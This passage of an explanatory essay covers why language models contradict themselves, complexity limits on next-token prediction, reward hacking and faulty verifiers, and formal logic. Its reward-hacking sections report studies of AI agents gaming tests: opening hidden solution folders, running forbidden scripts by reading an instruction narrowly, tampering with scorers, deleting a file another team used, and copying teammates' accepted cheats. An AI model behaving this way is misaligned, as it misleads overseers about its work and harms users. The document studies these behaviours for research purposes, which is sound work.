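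The training objective is another likely cause, because it rewards a model for predicting each token and not for making its predictions consistent with each other. Richardson and colleagues give the example "When driving, it is not safe to drink", for which "alcohol" is a sensible next word. Training on this sentence makes "alcohol" more probable there, but doesn't directly make it less probable after "When driving, it is safe to drink". The model has to learn the relation between the two sentences indirectly, from the rest of its training data.

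A simple calculation shows how weak the pressure against contradictions can be. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model leaves a 1% chance of a contradictory word at a point where the text is in fact consistent. Removing that chance would reduce the penalty by only

$$-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$$

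If the model instead learns to predict an author's favourite synonym with a probability of 40% rather than 20%, it reduces the penalty by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, nearly 70 times as much. The contradiction could matter far more to a reader than the synonym. Still, the objective favours consistency wherever the training text is consistent, so a good enough predictor would learn to be consistent there.

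Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task on which next-token training fails more badly. It is like finding a route on a map where several roads leave a central town and never meet again. The model receives a list of the road segments, the starting town and the destination, and has to write out the route. The task is easy if the model works backwards from the destination, since only one road leads there.

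During training, however, the model is given the correct route up to each point and has to predict the next town. After the first town, it can find each later one by looking up the only segment that continues from the current town, so it can fit most of the training data without learning to plan. Only the choice of the first town requires looking ahead, and the model learns little about that choice from training. A transformer and a Mamba model, which is a different kind of network, both failed on new maps of the same kind. Training the models to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

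This is good evidence that next-token training can cause reasoning failures, but the failure isn't a contradiction, because a model that guesses the wrong first town can still follow a valid road to the wrong place. Current reasoning models still generate one token at a time, but their training combines next-token prediction with reinforcement learning, which scores complete answers.

### When the next token is a hard problem

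Even ideal training might not be enough, because some next-token probabilities take too long to compute. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, using texts that are easy to check but hard to write.

Each text in their construction is a logical formula followed by a solution to it. One example uses four variables, each of which is true (1) or false (0):

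$$(A_1 \text{ or not } A_2 \text{ or } A_3) \text{ and } (A_1 \text{ or not } A_4)$$

The text continues with a solution like 1101, which makes $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_4$ true and $A_3$ false. A program checks the solution by substituting these values into the formula, which is quick even when the formula is long.

Suppose a model is given the formula and must output the probability that the next digit is 1. All solutions are equally likely, so calculating this probability requires counting them. If $A_1$ is true, the formula holds whatever the other three values are, which gives 8 solutions. If $A_1$ is false, $A_4$ must also be false, and three of the four combinations of $A_2$ and $A_3$ work, which gives 3 more. The correct probability is therefore 8/11, or about 73%.

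Four variables have only 16 combinations to try, but 100 variables have more than $10^{30}$. Even determining whether the next-digit probability is above zero can be very hard. For any formula F, we can add a new first variable and write "the new variable is false, or F is true". This longer formula always has a solution, because the new variable can be false, but it has a solution starting with 1 only if F is satisfiable. A model that could always determine whether 1 was possible as the next digit could therefore determine whether any given formula is satisfiable.

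That question is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time, or in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving one would prove that P = NP.

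Lin and colleagues assume something slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, written

$$\text{NP} \not\subseteq \text{P/poly}$$

P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with the help of a stored "advice" text. The advice can differ for each input length, but its size may grow only polynomially with that length. In a language model, the trained parameters correspond to the advice. The assumption, which most complexity theorists believe, is that no such advice lets a program solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, however much computation went into producing it.

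Under this assumption, no family of next-token predictors with polynomial running time and size can give the right probabilities at every length. Nor can any such family give a positive probability to exactly the right texts. Lin and colleagues also rule out approximating the probabilities to within any constant factor, even with randomness. Kim and colleagues prove a related result from P ≠ NP alone, for a single model that doesn't grow with the length of the text.

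In October 2026, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP turned out to be false. This was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT, the version of the problem with at most three variables in each bracket, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of its algorithm as roughly

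$$\exp\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)$$

This grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and Lin and colleagues' assumption is unaffected. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. Its algorithm counts the solutions as well, which the 8/11 calculation requires.

Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that a language model must contradict itself. A model could stay consistent by writing only formulas that it can solve, though it would then leave out many valid texts. The theorem also concerns texts that grow without limit, so it can't explain a wrong answer to the puzzle about Bob and Diana, which has only 24 orderings to consider, or a model that names Madrid as "not the capital of Spain".

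Formal systems face the same difficulty. Checking a set of statements for consistency means checking whether it is satisfiable, so if P ≠ NP, every solver that always answers correctly is slow on some inputs. In practice, though, a solver can run for as long as the problem requires, while a network does a limited amount of computation before each token.

### What written-out reasoning changes

Lin and colleagues also describe how a model can avoid this limit by writing hidden text before the visible text. Suppose a model first writes the solution 1101 in hidden text, then writes only brackets that this solution makes true. Each bracket is easy to check, and the finished formula must be satisfiable. A crime novelist who decides who the murderer is before writing the clues has the same advantage. Hidden text written after the visible text adds no power. Hidden text also helps less when a user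 supplies the formula, because the model must then find a solution instead of starting from one.

Chain-of-thought reasoning gives models this kind of working space. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what it adds in theory. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so without written steps it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the input is. Under realistic limits on numerical precision, it can then decide only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes.

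*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a network of links connects two points, a problem that is probably outside this class. Checking consistency can require solving a similar problem. To find out whether a long list of claims like "Anna is older than Ben" is contradictory, we have to follow the claims from person to person and see whether they ever lead back to the start.

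In theory, a few written steps don't help much. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model stays within TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves this with a circuit that tries all possible chains at once. With a two-token vocabulary, for example, an input of 1,024 tokens allows log₂ 1,024 = 10 steps, and so only 1,024 different chains.

But if the number of reasoning steps can grow polynomially with the input length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which include following a long list of comparisons. Unless P = NP, this excludes NP-complete problems, so even long reasoning wouldn't make every consistency check feasible. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

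Kurtulush compared direct answers, usually limited to 32 tokens, with answers that could include up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by at most 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests that depend more on knowledge. These results fit the idea that written steps help with problems that need many operations in sequence. However, the theorem that inspired the study applies only to prompts far longer than could physically exist, so it can't directly explain the results.

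Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one response while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written reasoning, even very large models handled no more than six. With it, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. These models date from 2025, but the comparison shows how much written steps can help a model that still predicts one token at a time.

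### Do errors build up?

Longer reasoning also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no mistake, like the book of 100 statements in the preface paradox.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who used it in 2023 to claim that models of this kind are doomed. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, is a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves with $N$ discs. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses an illustrative error rate of 5% per move. By this argument, a model with that error rate would have a 20% chance of solving the puzzle with five discs but only about a 0.15% chance with seven.

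The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every step has the same chance of being wrong.
- A mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another.
- Any departure from the expected text counts as a mistake.
- The model never repairs a mistake.

The argument applies equally to a person who makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a calculation and never checks the work, so it has little to do with randomness or tokens. Also, not every mistake is a contradiction. A model that starts from the wrong birth year and subtracts correctly gets the wrong age without contradicting itself.

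Small reductions in the error rate per step also make much longer error-free chains possible. The chance that a chain has no errors falls to half after about 69 steps at a 1% error rate, and after about 693 steps at 0.1%.

Arbuzov and colleagues object to treating every token alike. They cite estimates that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. If 9 tokens in 100 each have a 1% chance of error and the others are almost certain to be correct, the chance that all 100 are correct is about $0.99^9$, or 91%. But they haven't fitted their model to data, and a calculation in which every digit matters may have few tokens that are almost certain to be correct.

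Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, so accuracy can fall faster than the simple formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, accuracy on later turns fell further, and using larger models didn't remove the effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that accuracy stayed almost perfect on short tasks and then collapsed instead of declining smoothly.

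If a model notices and correctly fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a 1% error rate per step falls to an effective rate of 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without a lasting mistake rises from 37% to about 90%. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest adding a program that detects an error and makes the model go back and try something else. A solver could do this for some kinds of step. A model can also catch its own mistakes, although Sinha and colleagues found that simply telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

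Training models to reason before they answer worked better. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. A model that works out each answer afresh doesn't carry over earlier mistakes, but it may contradict a previous answer without pointing out the change.

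## What reward hacking is and what produces it

Experiments from 2026 suggest that reward hacking comes mainly from optimising a model against a verifier that accepts some wrong outputs. Cao and colleagues instead attribute both reward hacking and inconsistency to next-token prediction.

### Proxies and true rewards

Developers can rarely write down everything they want, so they reward a system for something easier to measure, which researchers call a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, say that a proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

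$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises from 0 to 1, while the number of clean rooms falls from 2 to 1.

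Rewarding the robot for both the attic and the bedroom seems to fix this. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy can't be hacked. Each extra point of reward means one more clean room, and the most the robot can neglect in exchange is the kitchen. But suppose it can also decide at random:

| What the robot does | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all rooms) |
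|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Cleans the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Cleans the attic, and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A robot that stops cleaning the kitchen and instead cleans the bedroom half the time earns, on average, half a point more reward but leaves the owner with 0.5 fewer clean rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If we allow all policies, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same reward. A system can't learn anything from the second kind of proxy.

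The argument is simplest for a system that can pick one of two policies at random and stick to it. If no policy is best under both rewards, switching from the truly best policy to the one with the highest proxy reward is a hack. A similar argument applies if no policy is worst under both. The remaining case is that the two rewards share a best policy and a worst one. By mixing these two in different proportions, the system can match the value of any other policy under either reward. Suppose a policy is worth as much as a mix with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only a 40% chance under the proxy. Switching from that policy to a 50% mix raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the percentages are reversed, switching from the mix to the policy is a hack. The proxy is safe only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, and then both rewards rank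 all policies identically.

The theorem shows that a hack exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". For example, an agent that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would do badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well on the true reward. This possibility makes the proxy hackable under their definition, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change.

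*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimisation that produces a policy with a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The two definitions can conflict. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 60%, and further training lowers it to 50% while the proxy reward keeps rising. The last stage shows that the proxy is hackable, but the model is still more accurate than it was at the start, so this isn't reward hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition if the original model is the base policy.

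### Faults that resemble reward hacking

Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) treats "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming, and also includes tampering with the mechanism that delivers the reward. But even a broad definition should exclude some faults. Suppose a user asks for a program that recognises prime numbers, and the tests check only that it accepts 3, 5 and 7 and rejects 8. A model could go wrong in several ways:

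- It hallucinates, for example by calling a library function that doesn't exist.
- It makes an honest error and writes a program that accepts every odd number above 1. The program passes the tests but wrongly accepts 9.
- It writes a correct program but explains it badly, perhaps saying that 9 isn't prime because it is odd.
- It hacks the tests with a program that accepts exactly the numbers 3, 5 and 7.

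The honest error and the hack both earn full reward for a wrong program, so they can't be distinguished by reward alone. It would help to add tests for 9, which the honest program wrongly accepts, and 11, which the hack wrongly rejects, and then let the model try again. A model that had made an honest error would probably correct its rule, while one that was hacking might just add 11 to its list.

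Most complaints about AI agents are about faults other than reward hacking. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports from users. Its automatic classifier labels 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as "overeagerness", the most common label. Nobody has verified the reports, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what users complain about.

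Cao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for right answers reached by invalid steps, as when a model gets both multiplications in a pizza problem wrong but still arrives at 48 slices. The term seems fair if the developers also want sound reasoning, as they would for a mathematical proof or a tutor's explanation. If they only want the number of slices, the reward has measured what they wanted.

The term is also hard to apply to the 39.3% of steps that a solver disproved in chains with correct answers. A reward that checks only the answer is the same for valid and invalid reasoning, so it doesn't directly encourage invalid steps. It would encourage them if invalid shortcuts reached the right answer more reliably, but the solver disproved a larger share of steps (52.4%) in chains with wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers would therefore tend to favour chains with fewer bad steps, although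 part of the difference may come from some problems being easier than others.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested how rewarding only the answer affects a model's reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security rule allows or blocks an AI agent's action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a program can work out exactly which ones mattered. Before training, the model's reasons scored 0.731 for quality, where 1 is perfect. One version of the training rewarded only the correct word, "allow" or "block". The model already got this right almost every time, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its reasons scored 0.714 at the end, a change within the margin of error, so the answer-only reward left bad reasoning in place but didn't clearly make it worse.

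Cao and colleagues also base the reward in their own reinforcement learning on the final answer, with adjustments for format, length and the number of calls to the solver. So a model could still earn a high reward for a chain with disproved steps, which they call reward hacking.

### Is the cause the sampling or the verifier?

Arunkumar and colleagues also trained the same model with other verifiers. When the reward measured the quality of the reasons exactly, quality rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Another verifier checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to settle the decision. A sufficient list stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. By the end of training, the verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true quality had fallen to 0.667.

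Both versions sampled tokens from the same starting model and used the same training method. Only the verifier differed, so it must explain why the reasons improved in one version and got worse in the other. In ten further runs with different models and settings, training with the faulty verifier always gave worse results than training with the exact one, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. However, the size of the gap varied a lot, and all of these models were small.

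In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) found a much larger effect in a September experiment. Their model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if the rule is that 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the right answer for 112212 is 212112122112. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a "hint" that had those two digits right and at least one mistake in the other ten, so copying the hint earned the full reward for a wrong answer.

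After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test problems, up from 69.5%. Only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If $p$ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ is the share of those that are wrong, the share of correct answers is

$$c = p(1-q)$$

During training, $p$ rose from 0.695 to 0.994, but $q$ rose from 0.562 to 0.978. Differentiating the formula shows that correctness falls whenever

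$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers.

Moya and colleagues then repeated the training with audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer brought the model to 97.2% correctness. Auditing a random quarter of them brought it to 95.2%, with only about 72 audits per run. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1 in all of these runs, so the sampling can't explain the difference of about 95 percentage points between training with and without audits.

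They also simulated training on much simpler systems, averaging the effect over every possible response so that random draws didn't affect the result. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward still rose as correctness fell. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. So hacking can grow without randomness in training, but a faulty verifier doesn't always produce it.

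Developers can't solve the problem just by studying their training records more closely. Two tasks can have the same prompts and verifier even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Moya and colleagues prove that no program can tell these tasks apart using the training records alone, because ordinary RLVR would produce the same records for both. Someone has to supply additional information about which answers are correct.

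In the language-model experiment, the researchers had already trained the model on examples of copying the hint, so the experiment shows only how reinforcement learning can amplify a hack, not how a model discovers one.

### When a faulty verifier does little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested a more natural kind of faulty verifier, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Published sets of programming problems often have too few tests, so some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used a different set of about 105 per problem.

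After 400 training steps, the model trained on the larger set did only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems. The statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the limit for a negligible difference. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but this didn't noticeably affect what the model could do. Zhang also inspected all 2,821 outputs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong, and many of the others reflected problems with the tests.

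The share of these outputs stayed level from the first few training steps onward. The models also produced the same wrong programs before any reinforcement learning. These programs looked like real attempts to solve the problem, similar to the one that accepts every odd number. So the training seems to have rewarded mistakes the models were already making, without teaching them to look for weak tests. Longer training or a more capable model might give a different result.

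The model with the digit task probably did so much worse because copying the hint worked on every problem and was easier than solving it. In Zhang's experiment, each weak test let through different mistakes, so the model had no general trick to learn. A faulty verifier seems most harmful when the model can find a shortcut that works across many tasks and earns more reward than an honest attempt.

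Sampling helps a model find such shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries, and a model that samples tries more things. But the same randomness also helps it find correct solutions, and the verifier determines which outputs training reinforces. In another set of experiments, which tested whether models would find a general rule or just list the answers, the models not trained with RLVR didn't take the shortcut.

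### A perfect reasoner with the same reward

Better logic wouldn't prevent this kind of hacking. In another version of the cleaning example, the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the robot gets one point for any clean room. Suppose its battery lasts long enough to clean either the attic and the bedroom or only the kitchen. A perfectly logical robot would reason as follows:

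1. My task is to earn as many points as possible.
2. The attic and bedroom earn two points, and the kitchen earns one.
3. So I should clean the attic and bedroom.

Every step is valid, and nothing in the argument is false or contradictory, yet the owner gets a value of 2.5 instead of 3. A robot that chose between the two options by tossing a coin would do better, giving the owner 2.75 on average.

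The digit task has the same problem. If we ask a solver for any string of twelve 1s and 2s that ends in the right two digits, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strings satisfy the constraint, and 1,023 of them are wrong answers to the task. The solver would be correct to return any of the 1,024.

People also engage in reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The admissions officers may have reasoned consistently about how to raise a rating.

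### How often current models cheat

The best recent comparison is from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The results include:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
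| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures appear in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion met the literal request but defeated its purpose, so it is specification gaming. It is quite different from a model learning to fool the verifier that trains it.

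Other tests plant an opportunity to cheat and record automatically whether the model takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) does this with games, for example by hiding solutions in files or leaving a bug in the game's code. The 12 models tested cheated in 8.5% to 28.5% of runs on average, and generally more often when the game was harder.

In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. They put the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", and counted a run as a hack if the agent opened them. They also varied what the instructions said:

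| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The "no warning" column probably overstates deliberate cheating, because a note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. But the method also misses any cheating that doesn't involve the folder. Under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

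Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. The four models other than Gemini each cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on no more than 2% on another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four in the folder test but least often on ImpossibleBench, so a single rate can't describe how prone a model is to cheating.

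Other agents' behavior can affect reward hacking even more than instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

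All these models generate text one token at a time, so that process alone can't explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, or why one sentence of instructions reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to zero. The differences fit the view that cheating depends on what training rewarded and how the model interprets the task. But the comparison between companies is weaker evidence about verifiers than the controlled experiments on small models, because Gray Swan's tests of finished models can't show whether OpenAI used better verifiers than its rivals, penalised cheating more directly, or trained its models to follow the intent of instructions more closely.

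## What formal systems guarantee, and how symbolic programs game their specifications

Formal symbolic systems avoid inconsistency, as Cao and colleagues say, but only if their axioms and assumptions are consistent. Cao and colleagues also say that these systems avoid reward hacking, and a formal system can't hack a reward because it doesn't optimize for one. But symbolic programs that search for ways to satisfy a specification have been gaming their specifications since at least the early 1980s.

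### What soundness guarantees

If a formal system's rules are sound, true premises lead only to true conclusions. Errors can build up over a language model's reasoning steps, but a long formal proof is as reliable as a short one if a correct program checks every step.

Soundness also protects against contradictions. If all the axioms are true in some situation, everything the rules derive from them is true in that situation too. A statement and its negation can't both be true there, so the system can't derive both.

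Soundness doesn't make the premises true, though. Consider this argument:

- Every country's largest city is its capital.
- Istanbul is Turkey's largest city.
- Therefore, Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

A proof assistant would accept this argument, since the conclusion follows from the premises. But the first premise is false, and the capital is actually Ankara. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that a formula expresses what its author meant.

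Even experts can choose inconsistent axioms. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a formal system for arithmetic, in which one axiom implied that for every property there is a set of all the things that have it. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Frege's system was therefore inconsistent, although it had a precise language and exact rules.

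### What one contradiction does

Suppose an office database contains the records "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting is not on Tuesday". In classical logic, which most mathematicians and solvers use, these records prove that 2 + 2 = 5:

1. The meeting is on Tuesday. (first record)
2. The meeting is not on Tuesday. (second record)
3. The meeting is on Tuesday, or 2 + 2 = 5. (from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is)
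4. 2 + 2 = 5. (from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first option)

We could replace "2 + 2 = 5" with any other statement and the proof would still work. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It takes one line in Lean:

`theorem anything (P Q : Prop) (h : P) (k : ¬P) : Q := absurd h k`

In words, for any statements P and Q, a proof of P and a proof of "not P" together give a proof of Q.

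Solvers have the same problem when they test whether premises entail a conclusion. A result of "unsat" normally shows that the conclusion follows, but if the premises contradict each other, the solver returns "unsat" for any conclusion. It would seem to confirm both that the meeting is in Rome and that it isn't. A careful user therefore first checks whether the premises are satisfiable by themselves.

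A language model that reads both records might answer "Tuesday" or point out the conflict, but it is very unlikely to conclude that 2 + 2 = 5. A single contradiction can therefore do more damage in classical logic than in a language model. However, the model might pick one record without mentioning the other, while a solver that checks these two records will always report the conflict.

### How to contain the damage

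A database with millions of entries will almost certainly contain contradictions, so its developers need a way to limit their effects. One approach is to divide the knowledge into contexts. Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984, combines a large collection of facts and rules of thumb with a program that draws conclusions from them. Each of its contexts, called microtheories, should be consistent, but different contexts can contradict each other. For example, "There are no vampires" can belong to a context about the real world, and "Dracula is a vampire" to one about Bram Stoker's novel.

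Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, recommend combining a system like Cyc with language models. They say one advantage is that such a system can document the source of the knowledge behind each step. A person can then trace an absurd conclusion back to the bad entry.

Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed another approach for databases in 1999. They define a repair as a consistent database that differs from the original as little as possible, and they accept an answer only if it is true in every repair. Suppose one record gives Mary's salary as 50,000, another gives it as 60,000, and a third places her in the Leeds office. If nobody can have two salaries, there are two repairs, each of which drops one of the salary records. Both repairs place Mary in Leeds, so the database can still return her office. It can also confirm that she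 earns at least 50,000, but it can't return her exact salary.

Paraconsistent logics change the rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer proves every statement. In the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979, a statement can be true, false, or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true, or both true and false, whenever every premise is.

Suppose "The meeting is on Tuesday" is both true and false, while "2 + 2 = 5" is only false. Lines 1 and 2 of the proof are then at least true, and so is line 3, because its first half is. But line 4 is only false, so the step to it is invalid.

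People rely on this step all the time. If my keys are in my coat or my bag, and they aren't in my coat, I conclude that they are in my bag. But the Logic of Paradox doesn't count this as valid, because "the keys are in my coat" might be both true and false. Some later versions allow the step unless a contradiction affects it.

### What Gödel's second theorem limits

We can show that a few statements are consistent by describing a situation where they are all true. For the puzzle about test scores, the ordering Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie is enough. Consistency is much harder to show for a system that covers all of arithmetic, because the situation must include infinitely many numbers. It would be useful if the system could prove its own consistency.

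Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. An inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, because it can prove everything. So a system's proof of its own consistency would give us no reason to trust the system.

We can still prove a system consistent with principles from outside it. Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that arithmetic itself can't prove. Someone who doubted arithmetic could doubt that principle too. Mathematicians trust their standard axioms partly because they understand what the axioms describe, and partly because nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of use.

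Gödel's theorem means that a powerful formal system can't prove its own consistency, so its consistency is a well-supported assumption. The theorem isn't evidence that arithmetic is inconsistent, and it doesn't stop a program from checking proofs reliably. Bugs in proof checkers are a more practical concern.

### A specification can hold for the wrong reason

A formal system determines which lists of statements count as proofs. It doesn't rank proofs or receive a score, so it has no reward to hack. But a program that searches for something that satisfies a specification can game that specification.

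Even without a search, a specification can hold for a reason its writers didn't intend. Hardware engineers might require that a chip eventually acknowledge every request. They can check this with a model checker, a program that examines every state the design can reach. If a fault prevents the chip from ever receiving a request, the design still passes because no request goes unacknowledged, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

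Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the chip's environment.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later developed a more general method for detecting vacuous passes. It tests whether each part of a specification affects the verdict. In the chip example, we can replace "the chip eventually acknowledges it" with something impossible. The requirement becomes "after every request, something impossible happens", which holds only if there are no requests. If the design still passes, the original pass was vacuous.

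*Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, qualifies the earlier result by citing studies in which the people verifying a system didn't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, engineers might reuse a standard list of requirements for a chip that deliberately lacks one of the features the list covers.

These passes are accidents, because the model checker only examines a design that engineers have already made. But a program that creates the design itself may find a vacuous solution that is easier than the intended one.

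### A robot that blocks the way

In reactive synthesis, a program receives a specification and automatically builds a controller that provably satisfies it. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a small maze:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
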